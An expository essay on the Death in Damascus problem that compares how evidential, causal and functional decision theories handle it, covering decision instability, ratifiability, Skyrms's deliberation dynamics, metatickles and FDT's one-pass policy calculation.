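# How Logical Decision Theories Choose a Policy Without Self-Observation, and What They Do in Death in Damascus

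## The Death in Damascus problem

In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has already decided which city to visit. Whichever city the traveller picks, his choice is strong evidence that Death will be there too. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the problem in 1978, in the same paper that made causal decision theory public, and philosophers have used it to test that theory ever since. More recently, it has become a standard example for a rival family, the logical decision theories, which tell an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision algorithm.

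### From the story to a decision

In Gibbard and Harper's version, from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day, Death knocks at the door of the man's hiding place. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him there because their appointment was in Aleppo.

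The tale is a variant of one in W. Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933), in which Death narrates and a merchant's servant flees from Baghdad to Samarra. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces it to the ninth century and suspects it is older.

The story is about fate, but it isn't yet a very interesting decision problem, because the man is simply mistaken about where Death will be. Gibbard and Harper therefore change the story so that he knows how Death works. Death uses an appointment book that states a time and a city, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in at that time. Death writes the book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. Knowing this, the man would take his own presence in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city.

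Their version treats the two cities alike. Later authors, beginning with Reed Richter in 1984, made travel slightly worse than staying put, which breaks the tie and gives a theory something definite to get right or wrong. The standard case here comes from Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The traveller values his life at $1,000, the flight to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. Death made his prediction yesterday and must keep to it. Counting death in Damascus as zero, the payoffs are:

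| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

The stakes differ between papers, but the structure of the payoff table is the same. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets survival at 10 and the trip at 1, while *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses $1,000,000 and $1,000.

A perfect predictor's prediction always matches what the agent does. This involves no backward causation, because Death makes his plans before the traveller starts to think, and nothing the traveller does now can alter them. Death's prediction is correct even if the traveller tries to be erratic by flipping a mental coin whose result he can't predict himself.

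Two of the four cells therefore never occur. The traveller who stays gets 0 and the traveller who flees gets −1. The traveller would get 1,000 or 999 only if Death waited in the wrong city, which the traveller is certain will not happen. Much of the disagreement between decision theories in this problem is about whether those two payoffs should affect the traveller's choice.

### Expected utility, and which probabilities go into it

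Under all of these theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and here we can measure it in dollars. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The hard part is choosing the weights. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have had more fun if she doesn't study. Her utilities are 5 for passing without studying, 1 for passing after studying, −2 for failing without studying, and −8 for failing after studying. Not studying is better in both cases, but she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and only a 20% chance if she doesn't. With those weights, studying has an expected utility of 0.1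 and not studying has one of −0.6. The probability of each state therefore has to be allowed to vary with the act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) does this with ordinary conditional probability. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world, and u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome when the two meet. Then

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. P(s | a) is the agent's probability for *s* on the supposition that it does in fact perform *a*; formally, it is the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. EDT therefore ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them.

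An act can be evidence of a bad outcome without causing it, which is a problem for EDT. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The same textbook gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and puts the probability of cancer at 80% for someone who smokes and 20% for someone who doesn't. EDT then scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so the agent gives up a pleasure to avoid evidence of the gene, even though abstaining can't change whether it has the gene. Defenders of EDT answer that a real smoker would feel the desire first, and that the desire already provides all the evidence about the gene, so smoking adds none. Whether that reply works in every case has long been disputed.

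Causal decision theory (CDT) changes the weights instead:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" stands for an intervention, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a graph with a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To intervene on a variable, we set it to the chosen value, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and recompute only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. In the smoking example, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, but no path of arrows leads from smoking to cancer. Intervening on smoking therefore leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, and smoking comes out ahead by exactly 1, however high that probability is.

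The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper, who used them for the two kinds of expected utility in their title. They computed U from the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to do this, that would happen". David Lewis and Brian Skyrms later formulated versions without such conditionals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these versions make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, so the graph version can represent all of them here.

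The best-known case with a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a 99% record has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT, the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the probability that the box is full. Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right after more than fifty years, but CDT does give a single answer. Taking both boxes dominates, meaning that it is better in every state, and the agent can work this out without predicting its own choice.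 The same argument isn't available in Death in Damascus, because neither row of the table dominates the other.

### The evidential answer

In the standard case, EDT recommends staying, because the traveller dies either way and fleeing costs a dollar. If he stays, Death is certainly in Damascus, so V(stay) = 0. If he flees, Death is certainly in Aleppo, so V(flee) = −1.

The verdict doesn't depend on perfect prediction. If Death is right 99% of the time, whichever city the traveller chooses, staying is worth $10 and fleeing $9. Staying is worth $1 more at any accuracy, provided that Death is equally accurate about both choices. That condition matters because the fare is so small. If Death is right about 99% of those who stay but only 98% of those who flee, staying is still worth $10 but fleeing is worth $19, so EDT recommends going to Aleppo.

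EDT's answer also requires the traveller to give each act a nonzero probability. Conditioning on an act involves dividing by its probability, so an agent certain that it will flee cannot assign any value to staying. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by having EDT skip acts of probability zero, so such an agent flees because fleeing is the only act left to assess. As long as both acts have nonzero probability, the traveller's opinion about what he will do doesn't affect EDT's answer.

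### Why plain causal decision theory has no fixed answer

CDT starts with a causal graph. The traveller's predisposition, which is whatever Death read in him in advance, has one arrow to his act and another to Death's location. The act and the location together determine the outcome. No arrow runs from the act to the location, so intervening to set the act to "flee" does not change where Death is.

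Let *q* be the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus. Then

U(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − q)

U(flee) = 999 × q − 1 × (1 − q) = 1,000q − 1

Fleeing is better when *q* is above 0.5005, and staying is better when it is below. The formula doesn't supply *q*; the traveller has to bring it with him. And since he knows that Death predicts perfectly, his probability that Death is in Damascus must equal his probability that he himself will stay. Plain CDT, which takes the agent's present beliefs and applies the formula once, gives these results:

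| Traveller's probability that he will stay | U(stay) | U(flee) | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 999 | Flee |
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 | Flee |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 900 | 99 | Stay |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1 | Stay |

The second row is the example in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A traveller who is 90% sure he will stay finds fleeing better by 799. If he therefore comes to expect that he will flee, his probability of staying falls, as in the lower rows of the table, and staying becomes the better act. Gibbard and Harper write, "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

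This is decision instability, in which the ranking of the options changes with the agent's opinion about which one it will choose. Some unstable cases still have an option the agent can settle on. In another example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon fills a red box and a green box according to which box she predicts the agent will take, while a transparent box always holds £100. Red looks best to someone with no idea what the demon predicted. Someone confident of taking red should expect £120 there and £130 in the green box, and so prefers green. Someone confident of taking green should expect £70 there, and so prefers the transparent box. Someone confident of taking the transparent box expects £100 in all three and has no reason to switch. The traveller in Damascus has no option like this, because whichever city he becomes sure of choosing, the other looks better.

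The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent has no probabilities for its own acts while it is deliberating. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, argues that it may have them, though CDT doesn't strictly need them. In most problems this disagreement makes no practical difference, because CDT's formula uses only the probabilities of states. The issue is harder to avoid in Death in Damascus, because the traveller needs a probability for Death's location and knows that the location matches his choice. Assigning a probability to Death's location therefore commits him to one for his own choice.

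Philosophers disagree about what the instability shows about CDT. Richter used cases of this kind to argue against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the milder view that they show CDT needs a more general form, without refuting it. Armendt sees no difficulty in them, because CDT evaluates acts relative to what the agent believes at the time, so the evaluation should change if the beliefs do. All of them could accept the table above, but they disagree about whether a theory of choice must give the traveller more than a verdict for each row.

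### Two ways to get a single answer

One approach keeps CDT's formula and adds self-observation. The traveller notices which way he is leaning, treats that as evidence about where Death is, and evaluates the two acts again. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum's wiki, describes an agent that observes its initial impulse, updates on it, and reconsiders, perhaps several times, until its decision is stable. The agent's beliefs about its choice thus become an input to that choice.

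A logical decision theory changes what the agent intervenes on. In functional decision theory (FDT), the version that Yudkowsky and Soares set out, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision algorithm, rather than on its physical act as in CDT. Death's prediction depends on what that algorithm does, so it changes with the output. If the output is "stay", Death is in Damascus and the payoff is 0; if it is "flee", Death is in Aleppo and the payoff is −1. The traveller can therefore choose to stay by comparing the two payoffs, without estimating how likely he is to stay.

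In the standard case, EDT and FDT both recommend staying in Damascus, though FDT reaches this answer by considering an intervention rather than by asking which act would be good news. CDT and FDT agree that Death's appointment was set before the traveller began to think and that nothing he does can cause it to change. But when he considers acting differently, CDT holds Death's location fixed, while FDT holds fixed the accuracy of Death's prediction.

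## How causal decision theory uses self-observation to reach a stable choice

CDT treats Death's location as fixed, but the traveller doesn't know where Death is, and his best evidence is his own inclination. Since the 1980s, philosophers have proposed several ways for a causal agent to use that evidence. Under the best-developed proposals, the traveller ends up thinking he is almost exactly as likely to stay as to flee. Their defenders disagree about what he should do at that point.

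### The loop

Under plain CDT, the traveller who is 90% confident of staying should flee, because fleeing has a causal expected utility of 899 and staying has 100. Following Joyce, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives two reasons why he shouldn't act on that result yet, neither of which his calculation took into account. He believes he does whatever has the highest causal expected utility, so learning that fleeing has it should make him more confident that he will flee. And since Death foresaw what he will do, he should also become more confident that Death is in Aleppo.

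Stopping after one calculation can leave an agent badly wrong about his chances of survival. *Death in Damascus* describes someone who would ordinarily have a 0.01% chance of suddenly travelling to Aleppo. When he hears Death's warning, he concludes that Aleppo is 99.99% safe, so he goes there and dies.

Suppose instead that the traveller responds in full and becomes certain that he will flee. Staying then looks better, so he becomes certain that he will stay, and fleeing looks better again. He can alternate like this forever because neither city is a self-ratifying choice. If he remains certain of either choice, he must either act against that certainty or choose the option that is worse according to CDT, given his own beliefs.

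### Jeffrey's ratification

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT, introduced the demand for a self-ratifying choice to stop EDT from recommending one box in Newcomb's problem. In 1983, he added a rule that one should choose "for the person one expects to be once one has chosen" (*Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, an encyclopedia entry). The agent first discards every act that would look worse than some alternative once it supposes it has chosen that act. It then chooses the best remaining act.

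To apply the rule, we have to separate choosing an act from carrying it out. Suppose an agent facing the 99% accurate predictor has chosen one box. The million is then 99% likely to be there, so carrying out the choice is worth $990,000 and switching to both boxes is worth $991,000, which means one-boxing fails. If the agent has chosen both boxes, carrying out the choice is worth $11,000 and switching to one box is worth $10,000, so two-boxing passes.

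These calculations assume that the choice screens off the act, meaning that once the agent knows what it has chosen, what it actually does gives no further evidence about the boxes. But a good enough predictor might also foresee slips, in which the agent fails to do what it chose. Death does in the standard case, where he predicts which city the traveller will be in. A traveller who had chosen to stay but found himself in Aleppo would have to conclude that Death was there too. Criticism of this assumption later led Jeffrey to repudiate the approach.

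*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines ratifiability without that assumption. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the hypothesis that the agent carries it out, with the probabilities of the states kept the same for every act. A causal decision theorist can use this definition directly. It doesn't help the traveller, though, because Jeffrey's first stage discards both cities, leaving no options for the second stage.

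### Skyrms's dynamics of deliberation

Skyrms's solution, set out in a book the same year, was to slow the loop down. His deliberator begins in a state of indecision, which assigns a probability to each available act. The value of this state is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities. After each calculation, the deliberator moves some probability towards the acts whose expected utility is above this average.

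Many rules for adjusting the probabilities of the acts would work. *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) explains that Skyrms requires only that the rule "seek the good". Such a rule raises an act's probability only if the act is worth more than the present state of indecision, and it raises the total probability of all such acts. Deliberation reaches equilibrium when another round would leave the probabilities unchanged.

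According to Pacuit's lectures, *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Skyrms holds that it would be incoherent for the deliberator to stop early and perform whichever act currently looks best. An agent that gives any positive probability to changing its mind after further thought has a reason to keep thinking.

*Deliberation Dynamics*, a simulator on the website of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, has Death in Damascus among its examples and uses this rule:

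new P(a) = (k × P(a) + C(a)) / (k + ΣC)

Here C(a) is the amount by which act *a* beats the value of the present state, or zero if it doesn't, and ΣC is the total over all acts. The constant *k* controls how slowly the agent moves. With *k* at 1,000, the traveller's deliberation goes as follows:

| Round | Probability of staying | U(stay) | U(flee) | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 100 | 899 | 180 |
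| 1 | 0.524 | 476 | 523 | 498 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 489 | 510 | 499 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 494 | 505 | 499 |
| Limit | 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

Whether he settles depends on how fast he revises his probabilities. With *k* at 100, the first round takes him from 90% to 11%, the second takes him back to 89%, and he keeps swinging between roughly those two figures. Joyce's version of the procedure likewise forbids the agent to become certain at once that it will do whatever looks best.

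The resting point is the tie in plain CDT's table, because the procedure stops only where the two acts are equally good. If *p* is the traveller's probability of staying, and so of Death being in Damascus, then

1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

so 2,000p = 1,001, and p = 0.5005. He ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee.

The fare makes staying slightly more probable than fleeing. Fleeing costs a dollar, so the two acts tie only if Damascus is slightly more dangerous than Aleppo, and Damascus is more dangerous only if he is more likely to be there. If the fare were $200, the equilibrium probability of staying would be 0.6. He would then give himself a 40% chance of paying $200 to die in Aleppo, although he could die in Damascus without paying the fare.

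### What the equilibrium leaves open

Joyce (2012) argues that an agent should act on all the relevant evidence that is freely available, and that the traveller has done so only if he deliberates until he reaches the equilibrium. The fact that fleeing looks better at 90% is evidence about what he will do, and so about Death, and he needs only a little thought to get it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that using all such evidence is hard for real people, since thinking takes time and effort, but accepts the requirement as an idealisation. Armendt lets a rational agent stop sooner if it has to.

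This argument explains what the traveller should believe when he finishes deliberating, but not where he should go. At the equilibrium, staying and fleeing are each worth $499.50, so any probabilistic mixture of the two is worth the same. Maximising expected utility therefore can't single out "stay with probability 0.5005" from "stay for certain" or "flee for certain". *Death in Damascus* observes that CDT needs an additional rule to output the equilibrium mixture. It is fair to ask why the agent should follow that rule when it values the policies equally.

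The best answer is probably that the equilibrium mixture is the only policy the traveller can adopt without wanting to change it. If he adopts "stay for certain", he will want to leave, and the loop starts again. Khan makes this argument, but adds that the traveller needs a chance device to carry out the mixture. The traveller would be choosing the mixture for its stability, though, since it offers no more expected utility than the alternatives.

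On Joyce's view, the traveller may go to either city once he has reached the equilibrium, and he doesn't have to choose the mixture. But this permission depends on his remaining undecided. If he takes the road to Aleppo, he will soon be nearly sure that he is fleeing there, and therefore nearly sure that Death is there. If he then recalculates, he will want to turn back. Joyce can reply that the choice is over by then. This is a good reply, but it is much weaker if the traveller can still turn back.

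Frank Arntzenius took a different view in 2008. He started from the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, which he drew from Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing. Plain CDT violates this maxim in unstable cases, and Arntzenius used Skyrms's procedure to restore it. But he doubted that people have chance devices in their heads, and he thought that supplying one would create a new decision problem with infinitely many options. He therefore identified a mixed decision with the probabilities that the agent assigns to its acts at the end of deliberation. His theory can be used to assess those beliefs but not to determine which act is rational, which he admitted was odd.

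*Cheating Death in Damascus* finds Arntzenius's position unattractive because a decision theory ought to guide action. It also shows that if the traveller actually follows the mixture, using a pseudo-random coin whose fall Death can foresee, he stays just over half the time, flees just under half the time, and dies every time.

### Indecision that Death can predict

So far, the value of being undecided has been the average of the values of the acts. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz argues that this is sometimes a mistake, including in Death in Damascus. He thinks of indecision as a distinct state of mind that causes actions just as a decision does, except that, as far as the agent can tell, chance determines which action results. In an earlier post, *Dicing with death*, he quotes Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

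If Death can predict how the traveller's indecision will resolve, averaging gives the wrong value for indecision. In the standard case, the average is $499.50, but Death will be waiting in whichever city the traveller ends up in, so he is certain to die. Indecision therefore gives him a 50.05% chance of $0 and a 49.95% chance of −$1, an expected value of about −$0.50. While undecided, he still doesn't know which city is fatal, so a firm choice of either one still looks worth $499.50. He would rather choose either city than stay undecided, but as soon as he chooses one, he would rather have chosen the other. If Schwarz is right about how to value indecision, the standard case has no equilibrium, and 0.5005 is only the probability at which the two cities look equally good.

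Schwarz supposes that Death is right 60% of the time about firm choices and 100% of the time about acts that come from indecision. The traveller then has a 40% chance of survival if he picks a city outright and no chance if he dithers. Still, neither pick is ratifiable, because whichever city he chose, he would think that the other offered him a 60% chance of survival.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that an equilibrium still exists. If the fare is zero and we add indecision to the table as a third option that always ends in death, Skyrms's procedure gives indecision a probability of zero and each city a probability of one half. But Gallow noted that giving each city one half seems to be the same thing as being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. He concluded that a defender of the procedure shouldn't count indecision as an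 option. Schwarz agreed that it isn't an option, but replied that any theory that recommends indecision has to account for what the agent will suffer for being undecided.

Schwarz doubts that Arntzenius's approach avoids this, even though it involves only beliefs and no chancy process for Death to foresee. He imagines that Death's sister is also watching and strikes down anyone who finishes deliberating unsure of what he will do. Simply picking a city would surely be better than reasoning oneself into uncertainty, but neither city is ratifiable in this case either. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) also argues that, in many of the cases that prompted it, Arntzenius's repair depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's repair.

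Schwarz is unsure what CDT should recommend when there is no equilibrium. Perhaps every option is forbidden, CDT makes no recommendation, it is indeterminate what rationality permits, or there should be a backup rule. In *Dicing with death* he notes that we can rank the unstable states by what each is worth to an agent who is in it. In the standard case, deciding to stay ranks first at 0, followed by indecision at about −0.50 and deciding to flee at −1. A causal theorist who adopted this ranking as a backup rule would give the same answer as EDT, but only after the usual method had failed to find an equilibrium.

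### Whether stability is worth having

A stable choice can also be a very bad one. In another of Schwarz's examples, the god Dionysos has predicted whether a traveller will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be in that city, and the traveller will lose 1 unit of utility if they meet. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas, and the traveller will lose 25 by going to either of the other two cities. In Homs the traveller will be tortured whatever the prediction was, and will lose 10, or 20 if the gas is also killing people elsewhere. Someone who chooses Aleppo will wish he had chosen Damascus, and vice versa, so neither choice is ratifiable. Homs is ratifiable, because someone who chooses it expects the gas and would rather lose 20 than 25. A strict demand for ratifiability would therefore send the traveller to be tortured in Homs, although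 he could expect to lose only 1 if he chose Aleppo.

Schwarz sees a case for accepting this result. Gallow would go to Aleppo or Damascus because he compares how much good each choice would seem to do to someone who had made it, which doesn't depend on ratifiability. A traveller who goes to Aleppo thinks himself 9 better off than he would have been in Homs, while one who goes to Homs thinks himself only 5 better off than he would have been elsewhere. If the gas cost 30, the figure for Homs would be 10, compared with 9 for the alternative, so Gallow would go to Homs.

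Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects the demand for stability altogether. He once thought that stability should matter somewhat in a decision, but came to believe that it gives the agent no reason for or against any option. If Rabinowicz is right, the traveller's inability to find a stable choice is uncomfortable, but it gives him no reason to choose one city over the other.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that a principle that looks like common sense leads to instability, given a few minimal assumptions. Suppose that the agent's choice can't causally affect whether some fact holds, and that two acts are equally rational if it doesn't hold. According to the principle, whether one act is at least as rational as the other overall should then depend only on how they compare if the fact does hold. Orthodox CDT satisfies this principle. If Gallow is right, avoiding instability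 requires giving up either the principle or one of the assumptions.

Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* combines the deliberative procedure with Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, under which an agent may give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. One simple way to do this is to square the probability of the better outcome. In the standard case, the acts then tie where (1 − p)² = p² − 0.001, which again gives p = 0.5005, but each act is worth only about $249.50 at that point instead of $499.50. This risk aversion doesn't change the probability at which the traveller is indifferent between the two cities, but it would make a safe third option more attractive to him if he had one.

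### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

All of this requires the traveller to assign a probability to his own choice. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that such probabilities have any place in deliberation. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says that they think assigning probabilities to one's own options "plays no useful role in deliberation", not that it is contradictory in itself. Critics sometimes attribute a stronger claim to them.

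One of their arguments starts from a link between probabilities and betting. Rabinowicz (2002) examines it critically in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* Normally, the odds that someone will accept on an event show how likely he thinks it is. But suppose someone offers the traveller $20 if he stays. He can collect by staying, so his answer depends on whether $20 makes staying worthwhile and doesn't show how likely he previously thought he was to stay. They conclude that if probabilities are betting odds, it makes no sense for him to have one for his own choice.

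Joyce replied that this relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief, and that being able to form beliefs about what one will do is part of being an agent. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also answers the betting argument, along with arguments from agency, vacuity and decision theory itself, and suggests several possible uses for probabilities of one's own choices.

Levi's position wouldn't help CDT, because the traveller needs a probability for his own choice to have one for Death's location. Without it he couldn't use CDT's formula even once. EDT can avoid this problem because it needs the probability that Death is in Damascus *if* the traveller stays. He can have that probability without any view on whether he will stay, as long as he doesn't define conditional probabilities as ratios of unconditional ones.

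### Metatickles and the evidential deliberator

An evidential agent can observe itself too, and some philosophers have hoped that doing so carefully enough would lead it to agree with CDT. The idea goes back to Ellery Eells. Imagine that you feel a tickle in your little finger whenever the million is in the opaque box. Like the smoker's desire for a cigarette, the tickle would already give you all the evidence that your choice could, so you may as well take both boxes. Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, the *metatickle*, which is its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Whatever the predictor detected in the agent can affect a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows them fully learns nothing more from its act. Its probability for the million is the same whichever act it supposes,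 and EDT's formula gives the same result as CDT's.

Skyrms found a gap in the argument. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, EDT favours one-boxing as long as the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. Eells and Jeffrey seemed to assume that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. If so, as an agent leaning towards one box grows more confident of taking it, the difference falls to 0.001 just before the agent reaches certainty. The two acts then tie, and deliberation stops with the agent almost sure that it will take one box.

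Skyrms had tied the difference to what the agent is leaning towards. Huttegger repairs the argument by letting the difference shrink as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent's leaning. When the acts tie, the agent still has something to learn about itself, so it keeps deliberating. Once the difference falls below 0.001, the agent rates two-boxing higher, and it ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

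Khan's paper applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, and there it no longer brings the two theories together. Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays, and *y* the probability that Death is in Aleppo if he flees. With the payoffs of the standard case,

V(stay) = 1,000x

V(flee) = 999 − 1,000y

so staying is better whenever x + y is greater than 0.999. As the traveller learns about himself, *x* and *y* move towards each other. The most natural assumption, Khan argues, is that they do so at the same rate and meet in the middle. In that case their sum never changes, and neither does the ranking of the acts. If Death is 99% accurate about both choices, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and the traveller becomes certain that he will stay. If Death is right about 99% of those who stay but only 98% of those who flee, the sum is 0.99 and he becomes certain that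 he will flee. Either way, he finishes with the answer that EDT would have given him at the start. Newcomb's problem works out differently because what matters there is the difference between the two probabilities, which is exactly what this kind of deliberation reduces.

The evidential deliberator thus ends up certain of one city, while the causal deliberator ends up divided between the two. Khan shows that they can agree only if *x* and *y* move at different rates, and only if the speeds of the two processes are such that the traveller arrives at precisely the causal mixture. She considers this forced. (She gives the causal mixture for her own payoffs as fleeing with probability 0.474. Putting those payoffs into the equilibrium equation, with Death 99% accurate, gives 0.449, but her argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

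The metatickle argument probably does not apply to a predictor like Death. When *x* and *y* start at 0.01 and 0.99 and meet in the middle, the traveller is certain that he will stay, yet thinks he has an even chance of surviving. He has had to stop believing that Death's prediction matches his choice, which is the one thing he knows for sure from the story. David Lewis objected early on that the metatickle defence works only for agents with complete knowledge of themselves. Huttegger answers that an ideal agent is the right test for a theory, but accepts that the defence can fail when the agent believes the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Death is such a predictor, because he can foresee even the traveller's coin tosses.

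## How a logical decision theory computes its answer in one pass

FDT's formula differs from CDT's in a single term, and that one change frees the traveller from having to estimate what he will do.

### The rule and its graph

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the value of an act under FDT as

F(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

and tells the agent to perform the act with the highest value. The sum and the utilities are the same as in the formulas for EDT and CDT. P is the agent's probability function, and G is the graph in which it records what depends on what. The agent's decision algorithm takes P and G as inputs and returns an act. FDT(P, G) is a variable that stands for the act it returns, so for the traveller its possible values are "stay" and "flee". (A full list of inputs would include the agent's utilities and observations.) The "do" works as it does in CDT's formula.

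FDT's graph for Death in Damascus has the same shape as CDT's, but the top node is FDT(P, G) instead of the traveller's predisposition. The traveller intervenes on this node, in line with the paper's slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The node has arrows to both his act and Death's location, so the intervention changes both.

The two top nodes represent different kinds of thing. A predisposition is a physical state of the traveller, with causes of its own. FDT(P, G) is a fact about a function, like the value of 6288 + 1048. That sum is 7336, and nothing that happens inside a calculator can change it. But someone who hasn't done the addition can be unsure of the answer, so they can assign probabilities to the possible answers and include the sum in a graph as a variable, with arrows to every calculator that is working it out.

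Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators computing the same sum on opposite sides of the world both subjunctively depend on that sum. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, that match is a coincidence and not subjunctive dependence, because buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

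Death doesn't have to run a copy of the traveller's mind for this relation to hold. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, he could look up the city in his appointment book, as long as the entry depends on how the traveller decides. The relation fails when a predictor ignores the agent's reasoning. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on her algorithm's output.

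### Why the graph needs a node for a calculation

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, considers the objection that the answer is built into this graph, because drawing an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction makes the prediction change with the algorithm. He answers it with a thought experiment about information.

Suppose someone seals two copies of a letter in envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. Opening one envelope tells you what is in the other, unless you read the letter before it was copied, in which case you learn nothing new about the other. Causal graphs generalise this. If neither of two events causes the other, then once you know all their common causes, learning about one event should tell you nothing more about the other.

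Now suppose you send calculators to Venus and Mars, both set to do the same multiplication, and you inspect every part of both machines before they leave. If you haven't done the multiplication yourself, you can still use the display on Venus to predict the one on Mars. You have already observed every physical common cause, so the graph must be missing a node. Yudkowsky argues that the missing node is the unknown result of the calculation.

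Similarly, even if the traveller knew the exact physical state that Death examined yesterday, he would still expect Death's location to match his own, as long as he hadn't worked out what he would decide.

I think this argument shows that the graph needs a logical node, but not that the agent should intervene there. A causal decision theorist could draw the same graph and still intervene on the act. Yudkowsky (2010) accepts in *Timeless Decision Theory* that one can use such diagrams without adopting his decision rule. Drawing the graph also requires knowing which dependencies to include, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out how to discover them is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

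### The standard case, step by step

With the graph in place, the traveller's whole calculation has three steps:

1. Set FDT(P, G) to "stay". The arrows put the traveller in Damascus and Death in Damascus, so the payoff is 0.
2. Set FDT(P, G) to "flee". The arrows put the traveller in Aleppo and Death in Aleppo, so the payoff is −1.
3. Compare the two. Since 0 is greater than −1, the algorithm returns "stay", and the traveller stays.

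None of these steps uses the traveller's opinion about what he will do. Setting the output to "stay" raises the probability that Death is in Damascus to 1, and setting it to "flee" lowers it to 0. Each option's payoff is the same whether he starts out 90%, 50.05% or 10% sure that he will stay.

The method also works when Death makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares model a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem by adding a variable for whether the prediction is accurate, which doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. If Death is accurate with probability *r* whichever city the traveller chooses, then

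F(stay) = 1,000(1 − r)

F(flee) = 999(1 − r) − r = 1,000(1 − r) − 1

Staying is better by $1 for every value of *r*, as it was under EDT. Even if Death is only guessing, staying is worth $500 and leaving is worth $499.

If Death is less accurate about people who flee, FDT can recommend fleeing, just as EDT can. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 99% chance that Death has read his algorithm and a 1% chance that Death goes to Damascus out of habit. He then has two possible graphs, and the second has no arrow from his algorithm to Death. *Cheating Death in Damascus* handles such cases with a more general formula that averages each act's value over the possible graphs, weighted by their probability. Staying is worth $0 on both graphs. Fleeing is worth −$1 on the first and $999 on the second, for a weighted average of $9, so he should flee. He still reaches the answer without estimating how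 likely he is to flee.

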